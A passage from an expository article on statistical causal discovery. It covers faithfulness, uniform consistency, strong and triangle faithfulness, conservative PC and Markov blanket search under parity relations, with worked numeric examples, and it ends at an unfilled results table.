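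Zhang and Spirtes identify weak arrows as a practical source of the difficulty. If the arrow from charge or the arrow from fuel is very weak, the direction of the last arrow is hard to infer, however strong the last arrow itself is. In *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, Spirtes and Zhang (2014) restate the 2003 result for whole graphs. Under the Markov property and faithfulness, no estimator of the Markov equivalence class, which is what PC outputs, is uniformly consistent.

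### When the problem disappears

If the investigator knows the order of the variables and has measured every common cause, uniformly consistent tests exist, and they do not require faithfulness. In the population of 1,000, the investigator would compare smokers with non-smokers separately among the resistant and the susceptible, then average the two differences, weighting each by its group's share of the population. This gives the effect directly from the distribution of observed variables, so it can be detected despite a near-cancellation.

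Randomisation also works. If a coin flip decides who smokes, Z has no influence on X, and the plain difference in illness rates equals the effect.

Spirtes, Scheines and colleagues tabulate which assumptions give which kind of consistency in their handbook chapter *Causal Inference*. The table below combines their results with the main theorem, for Gaussian or discrete variables without deterministic relations. A procedure can return "don't know" for some distributions and still count as consistent.

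| Order of variables | Hidden common causes | Assumptions | Pointwise consistent | Uniformly consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| known | ruled out | Markov | yes | yes |
| known | possible | Markov | no | no |
| known | possible | Markov, faithfulness | yes | no |
| unknown | ruled out | Markov | no | no |
| unknown | ruled out | Markov, faithfulness | yes | no |
| unknown | possible | Markov, faithfulness | yes | no |

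Measuring more variables does not solve the problem as long as hidden common causes remain possible. Robins and colleagues prove this for linear Gaussian models with any set of measured variables. A stronger version of faithfulness restores uniform consistency, but it assumes that near-cancellations do not occur.

Even in the favourable case, twenty yes-or-no confounders divide people into more than a million groups, most of which will be empty in a sample of 10,000. If the confounders are continuous, or the number of groups grows with the sample, there is again no uniformly consistent test unless we assume the probabilities vary smoothly from group to group. This problem also affects conventional observational studies, including those that never search for a graph.

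### How likely is a near-cancellation?

The theorem is about the worst case, and a Bayesian might reasonably ask how probable that case is. Robins and colleagues consider an investigator who assigns a fixed prior probability to each of the eight graphs and a smooth density to the parameters of each. If X and Y are independent, the posterior odds that X affects Y go to zero as the sample grows. The near-cancellations that could mislead the investigator occupy a shrinking region of the parameter space, and a smooth prior gives this region less and less probability.

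However, that probability shrinks slowly. In the smoking model, the prior probability of a correlation too small to detect falls roughly as 1/√n, so with 10,000 observations it is on the order of one in a hundred. An investigator who initially saw only a one in a thousand chance of no confounding should still believe, after finding no correlation, that confounding is present and the correlation happens to be too small to detect. Among the confounded models, such a small correlation is about equally likely with or without an effect of smoking, so the data provide little evidence about whether smoking is harmful.

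In *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge*, Robins and Wasserman prove that if the probability of no unmeasured common causes is small relative to the sample size, the data alone cannot identify causal relationships, even under faithfulness. They argue that professionals in epidemiology, econometrics and the social sciences do believe the probability is this small, because there are so many potential common causes that at least one almost certainly affects both variables being studied. They conclude that observational studies can never reliably rule small effects in or out, and that even a fairly large association is not enough to infer causation without knowledge of the subject.

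The 2003 joint paper is less definite about what investigators should do. It lists three strategies and calls all of them controversial. Investigators can measure as many confounders as possible, though they can never be sure they have found them all, and adjusting for the wrong variable can introduce bias. They can calculate how their estimates would change with different amounts of hidden confounding. Or they can keep using search methods that satisfy only weaker forms of consistency.

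The authors have been more forthright in other work. In a section of his lecture notes headed "Causal Discovery Is Impossible", Wasserman argues that nobody can estimate anything that depends on unobserved variables. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out a guarantee at a finite sample size. The paper he co-wrote also proves that pointwise consistent estimators exist under faithfulness.

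Glymour notes that some statisticians accept only uniformly consistent procedures, a requirement that sometimes excludes every possible estimator. He adds that disputes over consistency matter little to Bayesians, who may require only that the posterior converge for a set of parameter values with probability 1. The Bayesian point is a good reply to the worst-case argument, but not to Robins and Wasserman's, which is itself about prior probabilities. Their case seems strong for smoking and disease, where many plausible common causes are easy to name, but it is weaker where the investigator has good reason to think that many pairs of variables share none.

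Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, defends automated search on practical grounds. Studies of gene expression or brain imaging can involve tens of thousands of variables, with little background knowledge and too many possible experiments to run. Spirtes sees little hope of finding the causal relations by hand in such cases. Spirtes accepts that small samples and unmeasured causes are serious obstacles, and describes the realistic goal as a sufficiently good estimate from a large enough sample. But nobody can say how large that sample must be without assuming something about how weak the dependencies are.

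## From 2003: strong faithfulness and the guarantees it gives

Zhang and Spirtes proposed two assumptions of this kind in 2003, for linear models with Gaussian noise. Each sets a minimum size for partial correlations and reduces to ordinary faithfulness when that minimum is zero.

### The k-Constraint and λ-strong-faithfulness

Zhang and Spirtes rescale every variable to variance 1. The coefficient on an arrow from a parent to a child is then how many standard deviations the child rises when the parent rises by one standard deviation and the child's other parents stay fixed.

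The k-Constraint compares each partial correlation with the direct effect between the same two variables. For some fixed k above zero, every pair a and b and every set C of other variables must satisfy

|ρ(a,b | C)| ≥ k |μ(a,b)|,

where μ(a,b) is the coefficient on the arrow between a and b. If no arrow joins them, μ is zero and the k-Constraint adds nothing to faithfulness. The idea is that a small correlation indicates a small effect. Zhang and Spirtes suggest that many social scientists already assume something like this, because they drop insignificant variables from a regression and interpret the remaining coefficients as causal.

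λ-strong-faithfulness does not mention the coefficients. Whenever the graph does not d-separate a and b given C, it requires

|ρ(a,b | C)| > λ

for some fixed λ between 0 and 1.

The two assumptions differ on weak arrows. Suppose an arrow with coefficient 0.001 is the only connection between two variables, so their correlation is also 0.001. The k-Constraint allows this because the correlation is as large as the effect, but λ-strong-faithfulness with λ = 0.01 does not.

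### Why weak arrows matter

In a graph with the same shape as the car example, X₁ → X₃ ← X₂ and X₃ → X₄, an investigator might want to test whether X₃ affects X₄ with a given nonzero strength. The rival graph, which Robins and colleagues used, reverses the last arrow and adds arrows from X₁ and X₂ to X₄, so X₃ has no effect on X₄.

Here are two models, one for each graph, that both satisfy the k-Constraint with k = 0.5:

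| | Original graph | Rival graph |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of X₃ on X₄ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correlation of X₃ and X₄ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of X₃ with X₁, and with X₂ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correlation of X₄ with X₁, and with X₂ | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Telling these models apart would take on the order of 100,000 observations, or about 10 million if all the small correlations were ten times smaller. The k-Constraint does not prevent this, since it only limits the ratio of correlation to effect.

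Zhang and Spirtes's first theorem generalizes this. Under the Markov property and the k-Constraint, no uniformly consistent test has a sample size at which it will probably confirm the effect in every model of the original graph that has it. The proof resembles the 2003 one. For any sample size, they can make the arrows from X₁ and X₂ so weak that a test which reliably confirms the effect in the original graph also confirms it in the rival graph, where there is no effect.

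The test must therefore be able to abstain. Zhang and Spirtes modify PC so that it also checks whether the correlations of X₁ and X₂ with X₃ exceed fixed thresholds, and returns "no conclusion" if they appear not to. The modified algorithm is uniformly consistent for the four-variable problem, but it returns an answer less often. In an earlier draft, they said they did not yet have a general proof for other graphs, though they expected the approach to work.

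### The guarantee

Under λ-strong-faithfulness, PC needs no modification. By the second theorem, there is a test for any Markov equivalence class of whether the true graph belongs to it. The test always returns yes or no, and its worst-case probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows, however small λ is.

The proof is short. The equivalence class determines which partial correlations are zero, and the test checks each one separately, returning "yes" only if they all match. If the true graph is outside the class, at least one partial correlation is either zero where the class implies a dependence or greater than λ where the class implies zero. A test of a single partial correlation can detect either mismatch, with an error probability that depends only on λ and the sample size. If the true graph is in the class, the overall test is wrong only if at least one individual test is wrong,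 so its error probability is at most the sum of theirs.

The proof also works with unobserved common causes, so FCI is uniformly consistent too. The k-Constraint is less useful in that case. If X₁ and X₄ might share an unobserved cause, no nontrivial test of the effect of X₃ on X₄ is uniformly consistent, even if it can abstain.

λ cannot be arbitrarily large. Suppose a variable has three independent causes. The squares of its correlations with them are the shares of its variance that they explain, so the squares add up to at most 1. The three correlations therefore cannot all exceed √3/3, or about 0.58. By the same argument, λ = 0.1 rules out any graph in which a variable has 100 or more independent causes. Zhang and Spirtes note that for a fixed set of variables, some λ is small enough for every graph to have a λ-strong-faithful distribution, but this λ depends on the number of variables.

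### Strong arrows with a weak correlation

λ-strong-faithfulness also forbids near-cancellations between strong arrows. Take the three-variable model from Uhler and colleagues, with noise variance 1 and these coefficients:

X₁ → X₂ = 0.5, X₂ → X₃ = 0.8, X₁ → X₃ = −0.38.

The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is −0.38 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02. The variance of X₃ is 1.64, so the correlation is 0.02/√1.64, or about 0.016.

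*Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with the PC-Algorithm* (Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2007) uses a test in PC from which one can calculate how many observations it takes to detect this. The test converts the sample partial correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√(n − |S| − 3), where n is the number of observations and |S| is the number of variables in the conditioning set. Detecting a true value z at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power then takes about ((1.96 + 0.84)/z)² + |S| + 3 observations.

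| Pair | Given | Partial correlation | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | nothing | 0.45 | 37 |
| X₁ and X₂ | X₃ | 0.53 | 27 |
| X₂ and X₃ | nothing | 0.57 | 23 |
| X₂ and X₃ | X₁ | 0.62 | 19 |
| X₁ and X₃ | X₂ | −0.32 | 75 |
| X₁ and X₃ | nothing | 0.016 | 32,000 |

With 1,000 observations, the test misses the last dependence about 92 percent of the time. PC then makes the same mistake as in the window example and treats X₂ as a collider. Raising X₂ by one unit raises X₃ by 0.8, but the output has an arrow from X₃ to X₂, which implies that changing X₂ would not affect X₃.

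With enough data, PC would no longer return a definite but wrong answer. It would keep all three edges and leave them undirected, because every DAG that joins all three pairs belongs to the same equivalence class.

An investigator who knew the order of the variables could probably detect all three arrows from 75 observations by regressing each variable on the earlier ones. PC, which isn't given the order, depends on the one weak correlation. The model is λ-strong-faithful only for λ below 0.016. After rescaling, the coefficient on X₁ → X₃ is −0.30, so the k-Constraint holds only for k up to about 0.05.

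### Many variables

Zhang and Spirtes's proof adds up the error probabilities of all the tests. This works for a fixed set of variables, but the bound on the total error weakens as the set grows because there are more tests to add up. Four variables have 24 correlations and partial correlations, ten have 11,520, and twenty have about 50 million. Kalisch and Bühlmann showed that PC can still succeed with many more variables than observations if the graph is sparse.

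In their theorem, the distribution is Gaussian and faithful, and the number of variables p can grow as fast as any power of the sample size n. The largest number of neighbours of any variable, q, must grow more slowly than n. No partial correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1. The nonzero ones can shrink as n grows, but not too fast. If q is fixed, they can shrink at almost the rate 1/√n. Under these conditions, the probability that PC returns the wrong equivalence class goes to zero as n grows.

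Uhler and colleagues summarise the requirement as strong faithfulness with λ of order

√(q · log p / n).

The formula comes from counting tests. In a sparse graph, PC chooses from at most about p^(q+2) tests, and each fails with probability roughly e^(−Cnλ²) for some constant C. The sum of these probabilities is small once nλ² exceeds some multiple of q log p. If we ignore the constant, 1,000 observations and at most 3 neighbours per variable give λ ≈ 0.12 for 100 variables and 0.17 for 10,000. λ therefore grows slowly with the number of variables, but halving it takes four times as many observations.

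The constant makes an actual guarantee hard to get. Kalisch and Bühlmann give an explicit bound on the error probability, which they call loose. For 100 variables with at most 3 neighbours each, and nonzero partial correlations between 0.1 and 0.9, the bound requires about 4 million observations to guarantee a 95 percent chance of success.

The theorem also relies on a significance level that depends on the smallest nonzero partial correlation, which the investigator doesn't know. If that correlation is 0.1, the prescribed level is 11 percent for 1,000 observations and less than one in a million for 10,000. Kalisch and Bühlmann acknowledge that this rule is not usable in practice. In their simulations, levels of 0.5 and 1 percent worked best on average.

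Their largest simulation had 2,187 variables, an average of 3.5 neighbours and only 300 observations. PC found 80 percent of the true edges and wrongly included 0.12 percent of the missing ones. With 2.4 million pairs of variables, even this low rate would produce about 2,900 false edges alongside 3,100 true ones. The false edges are partly due to a lenient significance level of 5 percent. The simulations drew every coefficient from the range 0.1 to 1. Since none were negative, two directed paths could never cancel as they nearly do in the three-variable example, although cancellation inside a conditional test was still possible.

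### Is strong faithfulness close to necessary?

Because faithfulness is the limiting case of both assumptions, Zhang and Spirtes suggest that the stronger versions are close to necessary for uniform consistency when the investigator has little background knowledge. The limit alone doesn't establish that they are. The 2003 nonexistence theorem shows that faithfulness is too weak, but a much weaker addition than λ-strong-faithfulness might be enough. For example, Zhang and Spirtes show that the k-Constraint is enough in the four-variable problem if the test can abstain.

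Even PC does not need the full assumption. In a chain of eight variables where neighbours have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two ends is 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, so the chain violates λ-strong-faithfulness for λ = 0.01. But no arrow joins the ends, so treating them as independent causes no error in PC's graph.

Uhler and colleagues define a restricted version of strong faithfulness that covers only two kinds of partial correlation. The first is between two variables joined by an arrow, given a set of other variables no larger than the largest number of neighbours any variable has in the graph. The second is between two unjoined variables with a common neighbour, given any set that does not d-separate them. In the chain, the smallest of these partial correlations is about 0.19, and adding variables to the chain doesn't reduce it. Uhler and colleagues call the restricted version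 sufficient and "essentially necessary" for PC to be consistent. They include "essentially" because PC may not test every partial correlation that the restricted version covers.

*Model selection and local geometry* (Evans, 2018) provides the best evidence that some minimum is necessary for methods other than PC. Suppose X, Y and Z are Gaussian, and an investigator wants to distinguish the collider X → Z ← Y from the chain X → Z → Y. The collider implies that the correlation of X and Y is zero, and the chain implies that it equals the product of the other two correlations. If both arrows have strength 0.1, the difference is 0.01. The sample sizes below are again for the 5 percent level and 80 percent power.

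| Strength of each arrow | Observations to detect an arrow | Observations to tell chain from collider |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 190 | 4,900 |
| 0.1 | 780 | 78,000 |
| 0.05 | 3,100 | 1.3 million |

Halving the strength of the arrows multiplies the sample size needed to detect an arrow by 4, but multiplies the sample size needed to tell the two graphs apart by 16. Evans proves that the factor of 16 holds for any method of choosing between the models, because the two sets of distributions are tangent to each other near the point where all three variables are independent. Strong faithfulness accounts for this difficulty, since it applies to the correlation between the ends of the chain as well as to the arrows.

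But extra knowledge about the noise can make strong faithfulness unnecessary. Daskalakis, Kandiros and Yao (2025), in *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds*, study linear Gaussian models in which every noise term has the same variance. They assume only that each coefficient is at least b in absolute value and that no variable has more than d parents, with no limit on the partial correlations.

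Their method uses conditional variances. If the noise variance is 1 and none of a variable's descendants are known, its variance is 1 once all its parents are known and at least 1 + b² if a parent is missing. The algorithm can therefore order the variables one at a time, then find each variable's parents by regressing it on earlier ones. Up to constants, finding the order takes d log(p/d)/b⁴ observations. Finding the parents takes τ d log(p/d)/b², where τ is 1 plus the largest sum of squared coefficients on the arrows out of any one variable. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that the number of observations any algorithm needs is at least within a factor of d of these figures.

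The three-variable example satisfies the equal-variance assumption. The variances of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 1, 1.25 and 1.64, and with 500 observations X₁ has the smallest sample variance more than 99 percent of the time. Given X₁, the remaining variances are 1 for X₂ and 1.64 for X₃, so X₂ comes next. A regression then finds all three arrows. An investigator who knows that the noise variances are equal needs hundreds of observations instead of tens of thousands, and also recovers the directions of the arrows.

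However, equal noise variance depends on the units of measurement. If X₁ were recorded in units a tenth as large, its variance would be 100 and the method would put it in the wrong place. The assumption is plausible when the variables are repeated measurements of the same kind of quantity, but hard to justify for a mixture of incomes, temperatures and test scores. It is also the sort of background knowledge that Zhang and Spirtes's claim excludes. With the restricted version substituted, their claim seems roughly right for PC, but too strong for uniformly consistent procedures in general.

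### The smallest possible sample

The guarantees for PC give a sufficient sample size but don't show whether a better algorithm would need fewer samples. Wang, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal estimation of Gaussian (poly)trees*, answered this question for one class of Gaussian models. They knew of no earlier optimality results under faithfulness. Gao, Wang and Aragam (2025), in *Optimal structure learning and conditional independence testing*, extended the result to other distributions by linking it to the difficulty of a single independence test.

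Their graphs are poly-forests, which are DAGs with at most one path between any two variables, whichever way the arrows point. The car graph is a poly-forest. They assume c-strong tree-faithfulness, which has two requirements:

- If an arrow joins two variables, their dependence is at least c, both on its own and given any one other variable.
- If two variables are the parents of a collider, their dependence given the collider is at least c.

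The measure of dependence varies with the type of data. For Gaussian variables, it is partial correlation. For binary variables, it is the total absolute difference between the actual conditional probabilities and those under independence, averaged over the values of the conditioning variable. For general continuous variables, it is the distance from the actual distribution to the nearest one in which the two variables are conditionally independent.

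Suppose that with n observations, the best test can reliably detect a dependence of order n^(−1/α), but nothing smaller. Gao and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the hardest cases, the smallest sample from which any algorithm can reliably recover the equivalence class is of order

log p / c^α.

| Variables | α | Sample size, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 2 | log p / c² |
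| Gaussian | 2 | log p / c² |
| Continuous, with smoothness s | 5/2 + 1/s | log p / c^(5/2 + 1/s) |

The smoothness s is roughly the number of bounded derivatives of the conditional densities. With s = 1, halving c multiplies the required sample size by about 11, compared with 4 for Gaussian variables.

PC-tree, a simplified version of PC, achieves these rates. It tests every pair of variables for independence, first unconditionally and then conditional on each other variable, which takes about 490,000 tests for 100 variables. To make each test more reliable, Gao and colleagues split the data into batches, run the test on each, and take a majority vote. The error probability then falls exponentially with the number of batches. Since the number of tests grows only as p³, a sample proportional to log p is enough to make all of them reliable at once.

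To show that no algorithm can do better, Gao and colleagues divide the variables into groups of three. In every group except possibly one, all three variables are independent. The algorithm must find the exceptional group, which has dependences of about c. Each observation provides information of order c^α about whether a given group is the exception, and there are p/3 groups to search, so the algorithm needs a sample of order log p / c^α.

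For continuous variables, they had to alter the hard cases from earlier work on independence testing. The variables in those cases were pairwise independent but conditionally dependent, much like the staircase light and its switches, and no poly-forest is faithful to such a distribution.

Part of the difficulty that the formula leaves out is that c can be much smaller than the strengths of the arrows. If a Gaussian collider has two arrows of strength 0.3, the partial correlation of its parents given the collider is only about 0.1 in absolute value. Requiring c to be 0.1 therefore excludes colliders whose arrows are both weaker than about 0.3, even though an arrow of strength 0.3 is easy to detect. For weaker arrows, c has to be roughly the square of their strength, so the required sample size grows as the inverse fourth power of the strength, as in Evans's example.

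An investigator who only wants to approximate the distribution does not need to assume faithfulness. Wang and colleagues show that, for a Gaussian distribution that factorizes along a tree, a sample of order p/ε, up to logarithmic factors, is necessary and sufficient to get within ε of it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the expected log-ratio of the true density to the estimated one. Omitting a very weak arrow hardly affects it, although the graph is then wrong.

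Gao and colleagues leave the case of general DAGs open. They expect a similar link with independence testing there, with a formula that probably depends on the largest number of parents. But poly-forests also avoid the problem in the three-variable example, where the direct effect of X₁ on X₃ nearly cancels the effect through X₂, because they have at most one path between any two variables.

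## From 2006: weaker assumptions and algorithms that may decline to answer

Strong faithfulness gives PC its guarantees by assuming more than faithfulness. In *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2006) instead assumed less than faithfulness and changed PC so that it can leave some arrows undecided.

### Two parts of faithfulness

PC relies on faithfulness once when it deletes edges and again when it orients them. Ramsey and colleagues separate the two uses.

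- Adjacency-faithfulness: if an arrow joins two variables, they are dependent given every set of other variables.
- Orientation-faithfulness: suppose X and Z are both joined to Y but not to each other. If Y is a collider, X and Z are dependent given every set that contains Y. Otherwise, they are dependent given every set that does not contain Y.

Faithfulness also implies more than PC requires. For example, if the two ends of a chain of four variables happen to be independent, the distribution is unfaithful, but both conditions can still hold, and then PC's output is correct.

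Orientation-faithfulness can fail on its own. Suppose a road closure (A) makes a commuter take the train instead of the car, and both are equally punctual. The commuter sometimes cycles and is then often late, but the closure does not change how often they cycle. The closure affects the means of transport (B), which affects punctuality (C), yet A and C are independent. PC deletes the edge A – C without conditioning on anything. Because B is not in the separating set, PC then returns A → B ← C, which wrongly implies that punctuality influences the choice of transport.

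### Conservative PC

Conservative PC deletes edges as PC does. Then, for each triple X – Y – Z in which X and Z are not adjacent, it tests again whether X and Z are independent given each subset of X's remaining neighbours and each subset of Z's. If Y is in none of the sets that make X and Z independent, the algorithm marks Y as a collider. If Y is in all of them, it marks Y as a non-collider. If Y is in only some, it marks the triple as unfaithful and leaves open whether Y is a collider.

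In the commuter example, both the empty set and {B} separate A from C, so the algorithm leaves the triple undecided. The Markov property guarantees that the search finds at least one separating set that reflects the graph. An accidental independence can add a set that disagrees with it but cannot remove it. So every arrow that conservative PC reports is right, given correct test results, the Markov property and adjacency-faithfulness. If full faithfulness holds, the algorithm's output is the same as PC's.

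Ramsey and colleagues compared PC with Conservative PC on random linear Gaussian models with 5 to 100 variables and 1,000 observations. They drew 95 percent of the coefficients from between 0.5 and 1.5 in absolute value, and kept the rest below 0.001 to create near-violations. Conservative PC reported far fewer false arrowheads than PC and missed almost the same number of true ones. They infer that PC identifies colliders too readily. Conservative PC was only slightly slower. It marked about 30 percent of the triples as unfaithful in sparse graphs and about 40 percent in denser ones, although randomly drawn coefficients give a faithful distribution with probability 1.

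Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, connect this caution with uniform consistency. A chain and a collider each have faithful distributions arbitrarily close to a distribution in which the end variables are independent both with and without conditioning on the middle variable. So no procedure that always chooses between chain and collider can be uniformly consistent, even if it is given which variables are joined. This result applies to PC but not to conservative PC, which can abstain.

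### Which violations the data can reveal

Conservative PC still assumes adjacency-faithfulness. Zhang and Spirtes asked how much of faithfulness an investigator has to assume. A violation of faithfulness is detectable if no DAG is faithful to the resulting independencies, because perfect tests would then reveal the violation even if the true graph were unknown.

The cancellation in the window example is undetectable, because a collider is faithful to the same independencies. But recording one more variable can make it detectable. *Weakening faithfulness* (Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer, 2016) works through two four-variable graphs that fit the example.

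Suppose the investigator also records the flow of cold air, and the window affects the temperature only through the air flow and the heating. The true graph is now a diamond, with no direct arrow from window to temperature, so the cancellation violates only orientation-faithfulness. Window and temperature are independent without conditioning, and again given both air flow and heating. PC uses only the first result and orients the edges so that the temperature drives both the air flow and the heating. Conservative PC finds both results and leaves the orientation of these triples undecided. It also finds that the temperature is a collider between air flow and heating, which settles the undecided triples and gives the correct equivalence class.

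Suppose the investigator records the thermostat setting instead of the air flow. The window affects the setting, the setting affects the heating, and the heating affects the temperature, while the window still cools the room directly. The cancellation hides the arrow from window to temperature, so adjacency-faithfulness fails. PC and conservative PC both return an undirected chain from window to setting to heating to temperature, which wrongly implies that setting and temperature are independent given the heating. They are dependent because the window affects both. The violation is therefore detectable, but neither algorithm checks for it.

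Triangles, in which three variables are all joined to each other, are special because a cancellation inside one can hide an edge and leave a triple that looks genuine. If X and Z seem independent without conditioning on a non-collider Y, the triple looks like a collider. If they seem independent given a collider Y, it looks like a chain or a fork. Triangle-faithfulness rules out both cases by requiring X and Z in every triangle to be dependent given any set that leaves the path through Y open at Y. Such a set excludes Y if Y is a non-collider and includes it if Y is a collider.

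Zhang and Spirtes proved that all other violations are detectable if triangle-faithfulness, the Markov property and minimality hold. Minimality means that removing any arrow from the true graph would break the Markov property. So an investigator who worries about cancellation has a reason to measure intermediate variables, though this helps only if they carry the whole direct effect, because otherwise the triangle remains.

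Spirtes and Zhang turned the result into an algorithm, the very conservative SGS. (SGS is a slower predecessor of PC that tries every conditioning set.) The very conservative version treats each deleted edge as only apparently absent. After orienting what it can, it checks whether every graph still compatible with its output satisfies the Markov property in the data, and it confirms that the edges are absent only if every such graph does. In the thermostat example the check fails, so the algorithm keeps the three edges it has found, which are correct, and leaves open whether there are others.

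The algorithm can require a large number of tests. With 20 variables, there are 262,144 possible conditioning sets for each pair. If the number of ambiguous triples is a, the final check may have to cover 2^a equivalence classes. The check can also fail when no edge is missing, so the algorithm sometimes withholds a correct answer that conservative PC would have given. Zhalama and colleagues also lacked a practical algorithm that is provably correct under triangle-faithfulness, and proposed heuristics that combine conservative PC with a search for the best-scoring graph.

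### k-triangle-faithfulness

Triangle-faithfulness forbids exact cancellations in triangles but allows near-cancellations, so it cannot give uniform consistency. In 2014, Spirtes and Zhang added a minimum size. With every variable rescaled to variance 1, let e(X,Z) be the coefficient on the arrow between X and Z. For some fixed k above zero, k-triangle-faithfulness requires

|ρ(X,Z | W)| ≥ k |e(X,Z)|

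for every triangle X, Y, Z and every set W that contains Y if Y is a collider between X and Z, and does not contain Y if it is a non-collider. The 2003 k-Constraint imposed the same inequality on all pairs and all conditioning sets. Here it applies only inside triangles. Unlike λ-strong-faithfulness, the assumption allows arbitrarily weak arrows.

The estimator returns coefficients as well as a graph. It works as follows.

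1. Delete the edge between two variables if they test as independent given any set of the others.
2. For each triple X – Y – Z whose ends are no longer joined, mark Y as a collider if X and Z test as independent given some set without Y and dependent given every set with Y. The partial correlations in the two cases must also differ by at least L, a margin that the investigator chooses. Use the mirror image of this rule for non-colliders, and mark all other triples as ambiguous. Then orient any further edges that follow.
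3. Check the Markov property as in the very conservative SGS. If the check fails, return "unknown" for every pair of variables.
4. If it succeeds, report a coefficient of 0 for every pair without an edge. Where all the edges at a variable have a direction, regress the variable on its parents and report the coefficients. Return "unknown" for the remaining edges.

The margin L protects against errors caused by weak arrows in triangles. Suppose Y is a collider, and the arrow between X and Z is so weak that a test conditioning on a set containing Y fails to detect it. By k-triangle-faithfulness, the arrow's coefficient is then at most 1/k times the tiny partial correlation given that set. Spirtes and Zhang show that X and Z are then also nearly uncorrelated given some set without Y. The two partial correlations therefore differ by less than L, so the algorithm marks the triple as ambiguous instead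 of mistaking Y for a non-collider.

The estimator is uniformly consistent, meaning that its worst-case probability of error, over all models that satisfy the assumptions, goes to zero as the sample grows. An error means that at least one reported coefficient is wrong by more than δ, where δ is any fixed tolerance above zero. An answer of "unknown" does not count as an error. The estimator may also omit an arrow with a coefficient of 0.001, since reporting 0 is nearly right. This lets it avoid the 2003 impossibility result, which concerned the graph itself.

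The estimator can abstain on the four-variable problem from 2003. If the arrows from X₁ and X₂ into X₃ both have strength 0.01, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0 and a partial correlation of about −0.0001 given X₃. With L = 0.1, the algorithm does not accept X₃ as a collider, so it cannot orient X₃ – X₄ and returns "unknown" for that edge, however strong it is.

The estimator does worse on the triangle with coefficients 0.5, 0.8 and −0.38, where two paths nearly cancel. With 1,000 observations and L = 0.1, it will usually miss the weak correlation between X₁ and X₃, just as PC does, and report an effect of X₃ on X₂ that does not exist. The guarantee applies to this model only with much larger samples.

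The proof also assumes a fixed number of variables, no unobserved common causes, partial correlations bounded away from 1, and a minimum variance for each variable given all the others. Spirtes and Zhang say it is unclear whether their assumption is much more likely to hold than strong faithfulness, or whether the new procedures are more accurate in practice. Tests that condition on many variables have little power, and if a single check in step 3 fails, the investigator gets none of the coefficients. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) extends the approach to nonparametric distributions. Its version of the assumption is weaker than strong faithfulness but sometimes stronger than ordinary faithfulness, and it still excludes unobserved common causes.

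### Parity relations

The staircase light violates adjacency-faithfulness without a triangle, so the violation is detectable, but only in tests that involve all three variables.

Marx and colleagues proposed an assumption, 2-adjacency faithfulness, that allows for such relations. They call X 2-associated with the pair {Y, Z} if any two of the three variables are dependent given the third, whatever else one conditions on. The association is strict if X is independent of Y given some set of other variables, possibly empty, and independent of Z given some such set. Under the assumption, two variables joined by an edge may look independent as long as one of them is strictly 2-associated with a pair that includes the other. The pair must come from the Markov blanket of the variable it is associated with, which is that variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents.

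Marx and colleagues prove that three variables related in this way always include a collider, but from those three alone, any of them could be it. A fourth variable can identify the collider. Suppose the light also needs mains power, which sometimes fails. The power is independent of each switch, even given the state of the light, but becomes dependent on it given both the state of the light and the position of the other switch. For example, if the light is off and the other switch is down, finding the first switch up suggests a power cut. This pattern identifies the light as the common effect, so their orientation rule points all three arrows at it. A sensor that responds to the light would not have helped, because the rule needs another cause of the collider.

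The assumption still allows a superfluous arrow between the two switches, so an algorithm would also need something like minimality to exclude it. Some failures of the matching orientation condition cannot be detected. The original window example also violates 2-adjacency faithfulness. Window and temperature both depend on the heating whatever one conditions on, so neither has a strict 2-association. Marx and colleagues give an algorithm for finding a variable's Markov blanket, but not one for the whole graph. It modifies Grow and Shrink, a method that adds variables to a candidate blanket while they are dependent on the target and then removes the unnecessary ones. The new version also tries candidate variables in pairs. Marx and colleagues leave open how common such relations are in real data.

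Even 2-adjacency faithfulness fails when a light has three switches and is on when an odd number of them are up, because any three of the four variables are independent. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) therefore generalises the idea to parity relations among k + 2 variables. This k is a number of variables and is unrelated to the k in k-triangle-faithfulness. If the graph connects X and Y given a set S, k-order faithfulness requires a set of at most k other variables such that X and Y are dependent given that set together with any subset of S.

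Despite its name, this relaxation is not always weaker than faithfulness. At order 0, a distribution faithful to a collider violates it, because the graph connects the two parents given their child even though they are unconditionally independent.

Their algorithm, kOMB, searches for Markov blankets under this assumption and the further assumption that conditioning sets of at most l variables are enough to find the relevant independencies. Lee and colleagues first tested it on networks in which three fair coins determine a fourth variable, with a 10 percent chance of error. They drew ten samples of 100 observations from each network and searched for the blanket of all four variables. The scores are averages of F1, which combines the share of reported variables that are correct with the share of correct variables reported, and has a maximum of 1.

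| The fourth variable is normally 1 if | Grow and Shrink | kOMB, order 1 | kOMB, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all coins are 1 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| exactly one coin is 1 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| exactly two coins are 1 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| at least one coin is 1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| an odd number of coins are 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Only the last network is unfaithful, so the gains on the other four come from dependencies that are too weak to detect in pairs at this sample size. But the experiment cannot penalise false positives, because in all five networks each variable's blanket consists of the other three variables. A program that always returned every variable would score 1.00 throughout.

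The second experiment is a better test. Lee and colleagues used 5,000 observations from each of four standard benchmark networks and searched for the blankets of the ten variables with the most neighbours.

| Network | Best earlier method | kOMB, order 1 | kOMB, order 2 | Seconds, order 1 | Seconds, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
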